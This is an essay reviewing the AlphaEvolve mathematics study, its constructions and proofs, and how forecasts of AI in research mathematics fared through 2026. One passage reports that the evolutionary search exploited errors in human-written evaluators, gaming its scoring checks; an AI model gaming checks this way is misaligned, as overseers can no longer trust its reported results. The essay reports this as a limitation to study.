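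Some of the best hints came from earlier results. An earlier group had suspected that 112 points could fit on a 64 by 64 grid without forming an isosceles triangle, but had searched for many months without finding such a set. After studying that group's smaller examples, the team advised AlphaEvolve to look for nearly four-fold symmetry, with axes that might miss the centre of the grid, and to put most points near the edge. AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 points after a few days.

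The team gave AlphaEvolve hints in several rounds on the Kakeya needle problem, where the goal is to slide $n$ thin triangles over one another so that together they cover as little area as possible. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve's own methods did worse than a known construction by Keich, which works when $n$ is a power of two. The team put Keich's construction in the prompt, and AlphaEvolve extended it to other values of $n$, but the area jumped when $n$ was just above a power of two. Pictures of the arrangements showed one triangle lying far from the rest. The team told AlphaEvolve to avoid this, and the jumps shrank.

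Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They also got better at writing prompts with practice. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that encouraging prompts seemed to help too, though the team doesn't understand why. These observations come from using the tool, not from controlled comparisons. They still qualify the paper's claim that AlphaEvolve can work through many problems without much expert supervision. A non-expert can get a respectable result quickly, but probably not the best one available.

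Hints were not always necessary. One problem compares how fast the sums and the differences of a set of integers can grow. AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound on the problem's exponent from 1.0598 to 1.1219 with no human advice.

### From a construction to a checked proof

Good answers for many primes don't prove that a program will give good answers for all of them. In one case, AI tools supplied the entire proof.

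The case concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. The team looked for small ones in spaces over the field of $p$ elements, where $p$ is prime and all arithmetic is modulo $p$. In three dimensions, for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set whose main part consists of the points $(x, y, z)$ for which

$$y + z + x^2 + g \quad\text{and}\quad y - z + x^2 + g$$

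are both squares, with $g = (p-1)/4$ and 0 counting as a square.

Along a line in any direction that leaves the plane $x = 0$, both expressions are quadratics in $x$ with leading term $x^2$. For each such direction, we can choose the line's starting point so that both quadratics are perfect squares, and every point of the line then belongs to the set. A smaller collection of points in the plane $x = 0$ covers the remaining directions.

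The size is also easy to estimate. There are $p$ choices for $x$ and $(p+1)/2$ squares for each expression, which gives about $p^3/4 + p^2/2$ points. The extra points in the plane $x = 0$ add about $3p^2/8$. Deep Think derived the exact formula

$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

and wrote a proof. The team compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, which gave them some confidence in the proof. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for producing Lean proofs, then formalized it. The mathematical gain was small, since the best earlier construction had the same first two terms and a less precise remainder.

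In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction of size about $p^4/8 + 19p^3/32 + 11p^2/16$, and Deep Think produced a proof involving elliptic curves, which explained why the remaining error is of order $p^{3/2}$. AlphaProof could not complete the last step, formalizing the proof. The three-dimensional argument had been long but elementary, and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything it needed. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the mathematicians had to check the four-dimensional proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

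When checking the four-dimensional set, the team also found that, after trivial changes of variable, it exactly matched a published construction by Bukh and Chao except in one three-dimensional subspace. They had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but it could have been in the language model's training data.

### Making sense of the output

For Nikodym sets in three or more dimensions, the mathematicians contributed more. Tao (2025) reports in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* that, in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve deleted eight surfaces of about $q^2$ points each. Deep Think let the number of surfaces grow with $q$ and estimated a saving of $2q^2 \log q$, but labelled its argument non-rigorous.

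On reading the argument, the mathematicians realized that deleting points at random saves just as much. If each point is deleted with probability slightly below $2\log q/q$, a given line survives with probability slightly above $1/q^2$. Since about $q^2$ lines pass through each point, at least one of them very probably survives. This is easy to make rigorous, and it meant that AlphaEvolve's complicated surfaces were no better than random deletion.

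The mathematicians then saw that simpler surfaces might do better. A typical line misses a surface of high degree with probability about 0.37, but it misses a quadratic surface half the time, because about half of all quadratic equations over a finite field have no solution. It should therefore be possible to delete more quadratic surfaces and save about $2.89\,q^2 \log q$. When the team asked Deep Think to reproduce this reasoning, it found an obstacle to the argument, which is that a line through a point of a quadratic surface nearly always meets that surface a second time.

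Tao got around the obstacle by putting back a few of the deleted points at random and repairing the remaining failures with extra lines. He proved a saving of about $2.44\,q^2 \log q$ for odd $q$ and left a constant of 2.89 as a conjecture. Neither the changes nor the final proofs came from an AI tool, but Tao credits the AI output with leading him to the construction.

The same paper includes the plane construction from the hint experiment, with a sharper error term. The mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer pointed out that this construction is a special case of a known one. Neither AlphaEvolve nor Deep Think had established whether it was new.

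In the arithmetic Kakeya problem, AlphaEvolve's pictures were more useful than its numerical results. The problem is to find how large the entropy of $X-Y$ can be when the random quantities $X$, $Y$ and $X+Y$ each have entropy, a measure of unpredictability, of at most 1. The answer was known to lie between 1.77898 and 11/6, about 1.833, and AlphaEvolve improved the lower bound only in the eighth decimal place. When the entropy of $X+2Y$ was also limited, it raised the lower bound from 1.61226 to 1.668.

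The team then asked for one program to handle hundreds of such combinations, and it produced distributions that looked like bell curves on a grid. This suggested a general result. If one replaces $X-Y$ by $X + \frac{a}{b}Y$, with the fraction in lowest terms, the maximum falls short of 2 by an amount comparable to $1/\log(2+|a|+|b|)$. Tao took the lower bound from AlphaEvolve's examples, then guessed the matching upper bound and proved it with existing methods.

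AlphaEvolve had no way to improve the upper bound of 11/6 in the original question. Farnamfar (2026), in *A New Record for the Katz-Tao Sum-Difference Exponent*, has since lowered it to about 1.82635. Another automated system, CASPAC, discovered the proofs, and independent exact checkers certified them.

AlphaEvolve also exposed a mistake by the mathematicians. The de Bruin–Sharma problem concerns polynomials of degree $n$ whose roots $z_i$ add up to zero. It asks for which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the critical points $\xi_j$ always satisfy

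$$\sum_j |\xi_j|^4 \le \alpha \sum_i |z_i|^4 + \beta \Big(\sum_i |z_i|^2\Big)^2.$$

The team thought they knew all the pairs $(\alpha, \beta)$ that work and asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out the others, but it couldn't rule out all of them. In degree 5 with $\beta = 0$, for example, the team expected $\alpha$ to be at least 0.6, but AlphaEvolve could rule out only values below about 0.543. The team could see from its polynomials that reaching 0.6 would require all five roots to be the same size. In the key case where the roots are real, an odd number of roots of the same size can't add up to zero unless they are all zero. The team proposed two corrected inequalities, and Tang proved both after the paper's first release.

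The opposite danger is reading too much into a pattern. In the sum-product problem, an apparent improvement on the exponent 3/2 came from sets of about 31,600 numbers. Deep Think's analysis showed that the program started from Gaussian integers, which are complex numbers with whole-number real and imaginary parts, and kept those of limited size with only small prime factors. The team recognized that this was related to a construction by Erdős and Szemerédi, whose exponent is $2 - c/\log\log N$ for some constant $c$. This exponent tends to 2 extremely slowly, since $\log\log N$ is about 2.3 for $N = 31{,}600$ and still only 5.4 for $N = 10^{100}$. A computer search could therefore find an exponent below 3/2 at every size it can handle, even though the exponent eventually rises well above 3/2.

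A general claim of this kind needs a proof that covers arbitrarily large sets. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) gave one for a related question in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. They constructed arbitrarily large counterexamples to the conjecture that a large set of $N$ real numbers must have close to $N^2$ different sums or close to $N^2$ different products. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over $\mathbb R$ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026), an AI agent also disproved the conjecture, and a human author verified the proofs. The AI supplied both the idea and the argument, which is far more than AlphaEvolve could do in 2025.

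### Which problems suit AlphaEvolve

Georgiev and colleagues suggest using systems like AlphaEvolve to grade the difficulty of open problems. Researchers could run one on a large collection of inequalities and conjectures and label those it fails on "AlphaEvolve-hard". The others would be candidates for further work by people or computers. The label would have to specify the language model, because cheap and expensive models perform differently. It would also have to specify the prompt, because the Nikodym problem in the plane would have counted as hard until the team mentioned the target.

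The team thinks AlphaEvolve works best when a construction is within reach of current mathematics but nobody has spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool when progress depends on a deep new insight.

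## How does the study compare with earlier predictions about AI and research mathematics?

Researchers have predicted since the 1950s that computers would do original mathematics. Some expected a useful collaborator, while others expected a machine that proves important theorems without help. AlphaEvolve mostly improved constructions, which were scored by an evaluator that people had written, and this is easier than either of those tasks. None of the forecasters below predicted when computers would do this.

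### Predictions of a useful collaborator

Tao himself made the most relevant prediction. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, Tao (2023) wrote on 12 June 2023 that AI of about 2026 "will be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research" if people use it properly and connect it to proof checkers, internet search and symbolic mathematics software. He was then using GPT-4, which produced mathematical arguments that looked expert but often turned out to be nonsense on a close reading. He already found such models good for hints, and thought an expert could sometimes turn a failed argument into a correct one.

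On a panel in November 2014, Tao said that mathematicians might one day collaborate in groups of hundreds, with computers instead of human referees checking the results, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026). He did not say when this might happen.

### Predictions of important theorems

The oldest prediction is from 14 November 1957. Herbert Simon, speaking for himself and Allen Newell at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh, predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" within a decade. Simon and Newell published the address in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and Conversable Economist (2020) reprints the predictions.

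Simon and Newell had some reason for optimism. They and J. C. Shaw had written a program that searched for proofs and found them for some of the early theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to build mathematics from logic. But mathematicians already knew those theorems. Simon also predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997.

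In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy argued that computers should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, recalls that he and his colleagues took this for a joke, since it relied on only two data points.

AI researchers as a group were far more cautious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023 and collected about 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year if it chose to. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI could prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, or by about 2045. They gave the same chance that it could solve a long-standing open problem, such as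 one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. No other task had a later date than these two.

The most precise prediction is a bet from March 2025 between Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, and Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. In *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, Besiroglu (2025) bet that the best models of March 2030 could write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The AI must work without detailed mathematical guidance, and computing can cost at most $100,000 per paper. One lucky paper isn't enough, although Besiroglu accepted that a single exceptional feat, such as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would be sufficient.

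Litt judges the outcome of the bet himself and has said he would lean towards Besiroglu in an unclear case. He also gave Besiroglu 3:1 odds, according to a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). At those odds, the bet favours Litt only if AI's chance of success is below 25%.

### How far the November 2025 paper got

At improving constructions, AlphaEvolve plainly succeeded, with better results on 23 of the 67 problems.

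AlphaEvolve only partly met Tao's standard for a collaborator. It gave the mathematicians useful leads, including one that Tao followed to a new construction of Nikodym sets. But it was not yet a trustworthy co-author, because the search also exploited errors in evaluators, and people had to work out which results were new and which were correct. It could also work only on questions that somebody had already turned into a score.

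Other work from late 2025 came closer to what Tao had described. In October, Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve on a question about permutations, or orderings of a set of items. They wanted pairs of permutations with the most complex possible collection of permutations lying between them. Quanta Magazine reports that the resulting program had about 50 lines of code, but shrank to about five when the number of items was a power of two. By studying the short version, the mathematicians found that these collections form high-dimensional cubes. They had not asked AlphaEvolve to look for this structure, which had gone unnoticed for 50 years.

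The same month, Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT on a question from 1983 about whether a method for finding the minimum of a function always settles on an answer. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained correct and useful steps, which Ryu picked out and put into the next prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full version a few days later. ChatGPT was a real collaborator, but Ryu had to do all the checking.

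Nothing in the November paper fulfills the predictions about important theorems. Simon and Newell plainly meant more than the literal sense in which every new construction proves a theorem. A numerical record improves an upper or lower bound, usually by a small amount, and leaves the underlying question open. The result on Kakeya sets in three dimensions is a better candidate because AI tools also supplied the proof, but the mathematical gain was small, and people chose the problem and passed the work from one tool to the next.

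### What AI systems proved in 2026

Early in 2026, the best evidence still suggested that AI had modest mathematical abilities. Litt told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as a middling or easy Olympiad problem. In February, a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a test that gave companies one week to prove ten lemmas the group had proved but not yet released. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five proofs by OpenAI's model and six by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia appeared correct, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's. Litt wrote that month that he had misjudged even the existing models and now expected to lose his bet.

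Famous problems followed within months:

- In May an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Quanta Magazine called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model.
- In July Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions with a polynomial map that, as Fortune (2026) explains, has a constant determinant of −2 but sends three different points to the same place.
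- In September OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean formalization, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity, a result that De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, discuss at length.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased Claude model made a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August, which led it to raise a long-standing lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and Yang-Hui He reports general agreement that they range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. He also reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems with exact numerical answers, rose from about 10% in October 2025, just before the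 AlphaEvolve paper appeared, to about 90% by the following summer.

| Prediction | Deadline or date of even odds | AlphaEvolve paper, November 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao: a trustworthy co-author | 2026 | partly met | about right |
| Simon and Newell: an important new theorem | 1967 | not met | much too early |
| Szegedy: better than people at proving theorems | 2030 | not met | probably too late |
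| Grace and colleagues: theorems for top journals | about 2045 | not met | too late |
| Grace and colleagues: a Millennium-type problem | about 2050 | not met | too late |
| Besiroglu: autonomous *Annals*-level papers | March 2030 | not met | unresolved |

Tao predicted a "trustworthy" AI co-author, and he was right about the date and the tools. Yang-Hui He attributes much of the progress to models that use outside software, especially Lean. In September 2024 Tao compared an OpenAI model to a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student, but by March 2026 he was using AI regularly, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026). "Trustworthy" fits best where a proof checker has confirmed the result, since OpenAI's October papers included false claims. Predicting a co-author was also too modest, because by autumn some models could do most of the work on a famous problem.

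Simon and Newell were more than 58 years too early if the unit distance result is the first that counts as "important". A lower standard of importance could justify an earlier date.

The survey's dates, by contrast, were too late. The Navier–Stokes proof meets both of the survey's mathematics milestones, and it came less than three years after the researchers answered. A date of even odds is not a firm prediction, and some respondents surely expected faster progress. The wording of the questions also mattered. For another milestone, people who estimated the probability of success by a given year gave answers that implied dates twice as far away as those from people who named a year for a given probability. But wording can't explain the whole error, since halving the 27-year estimate would still give a date of about 2037.

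Szegedy's forecast is harder to judge, because "better than people" has no agreed test. Yang-Hui He now thinks the forecast was conservative. Neither people nor machines can yet resolve some problems, such as the Jacobian conjecture in two dimensions. But if the test is only who proves hard theorems faster, AI seems to have passed people about four years before Szegedy's date.

The bet remains formally open. The Navier–Stokes proof might count as a single exceptional feat, but it lies outside number theory, and the terms require the AI to have worked autonomously.

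### Was the paper a good guide to what came next?

Predictions based on the November 2025 paper would have greatly underestimated what AI achieved in mathematics in 2026. The paper tested evolutionary search, which needs a score that rises as a candidate improves. The largest results of 2026 came mainly from general-purpose models that reason in text and write proofs. The Navier–Stokes problem illustrates the difference. As Quanta Magazine explains, the prize version concerns what a fluid can do when the forces on it are smooth. Even a highly accurate simulation can only suggest that a singularity forms, not prove it.

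The team's doubts about whether AlphaEvolve could solve problems that need a deep new insight were fair. Applied to AI in general, those doubts would have held for less than seven months, until the unit distance result, which used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

Well-informed observers also misjudged which approach would succeed. Yang-Hui He had been saying since January 2026 that he expected Google DeepMind to announce a solution to Navier–Stokes by the end of the year, because experts on fluid singularities, including Gómez-Serrano, were working with the company, but its rivals announced one first.

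The contrast is less sharp for counterexamples, which are the kind of object AlphaEvolve looks for. After the system was announced, one trader on Besiroglu's prediction market suggested that AI might first find a construction that people had thought impossible and then write a paper about its implications. The unit distance and Jacobian results both began with such a construction. The Jacobian counterexample is quick to check, so somebody could have written an evaluator for it. But in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", Tao wrote in July 2026 that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. An evolutionary search would have needed a score that rewards maps that almost work, and it isn't clear that such maps lead to an actual counterexample. The unit distance conjecture poses a further difficulty because it concerns arbitrarily large sets of points, which no evaluator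 can test one by one.

The paper was a better guide to the importance of automatic checking. AlphaEvolve could use an unreliable language model because its evaluator filtered out bad programs. Developers now apply much the same idea in training, rewarding a model when software such as Lean accepts its answer rather than when a person likes it. Lean is much harder to exploit than a quickly written evaluator, but someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

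In the study, AlphaProof could not formalize the four-dimensional Kakeya proof. By August 2026, an internal Claude model had written a roughly 120-page proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, and Claude then formalized all of it. In September, Claude completed a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, a project Kevin Buzzard's team had expected to take years.

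### Reactions from mathematicians

In April 2026, Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that he spent about two thirds of his time using AI and that this was the beginning of a new way of doing mathematics. Tao was more guarded in the same article. He thought the models were good at finding the easy problems on long lists, but warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The AlphaEvolve paper is unusual in reporting its failures.

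Tao's concerns soon shifted from what AI could do to what mathematicians want from it. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, he argued that the field needs to ask philosophical questions about its goals and values (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he published a declaration, signed with 24 other Fields medallists, that objects to AI companies treating the solution of mathematical problems as a benchmark (Tao, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026).

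The medallists argue that a famous problem is valuable mainly because solving it used to require new understanding. Mathematicians would then spend years explaining, simplifying and teaching the solution. If a company rushes to announce answers, the problem is solved but much of this may never happen. Hurried announcements also make it hard to credit earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that the Navier–Stokes proof had already caused a dispute over credit, with rumours about its origins that OpenAI denied.

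The AlphaEvolve paper proposes the label "AlphaEvolve-hard", which also treats open problems as a kind of test, though not quite the kind the declaration condemns. The label was meant to help researchers choose problems, and the four mathematicians spent much of their time explaining what AlphaEvolve had found. Still, a company could easily use the same list to score AI models. First Proof avoids most of this difficulty because its problems are new to the models but mathematicians already have the proofs.

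The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish an answer from a solution. A Lean proof makes it certain that a statement is true, but a solution must also give people ideas they can understand and use elsewhere. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian problem to the mathematician behind the result, similarly told Fortune that current models supply the "how" without the "why". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) goes further and rejects the idea that the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems. On that view, a machine could outdo everyone at proofs without making mathematicians obsolete.

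Litt is less confident. In an August article about a meeting of mathematicians at OpenAI's offices, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as seeing a chance of a world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". Mathematicians have also had little time to reflect. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) describes planning to write about the subject in two successive weeks, but each time there was a new breakthrough before the piece was written.

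The unit distance result is some evidence against the gloomier view. People substantially improved on it within weeks, and related techniques solved other important problems within days, so the AI's answer gave mathematicians ideas they could use. But many experts could study this single counterexample at once, and they can't give the same attention to 722 papers released on one day. According to Yang-Hui He, Tao was telling audiences "We have to slow down" after that release.
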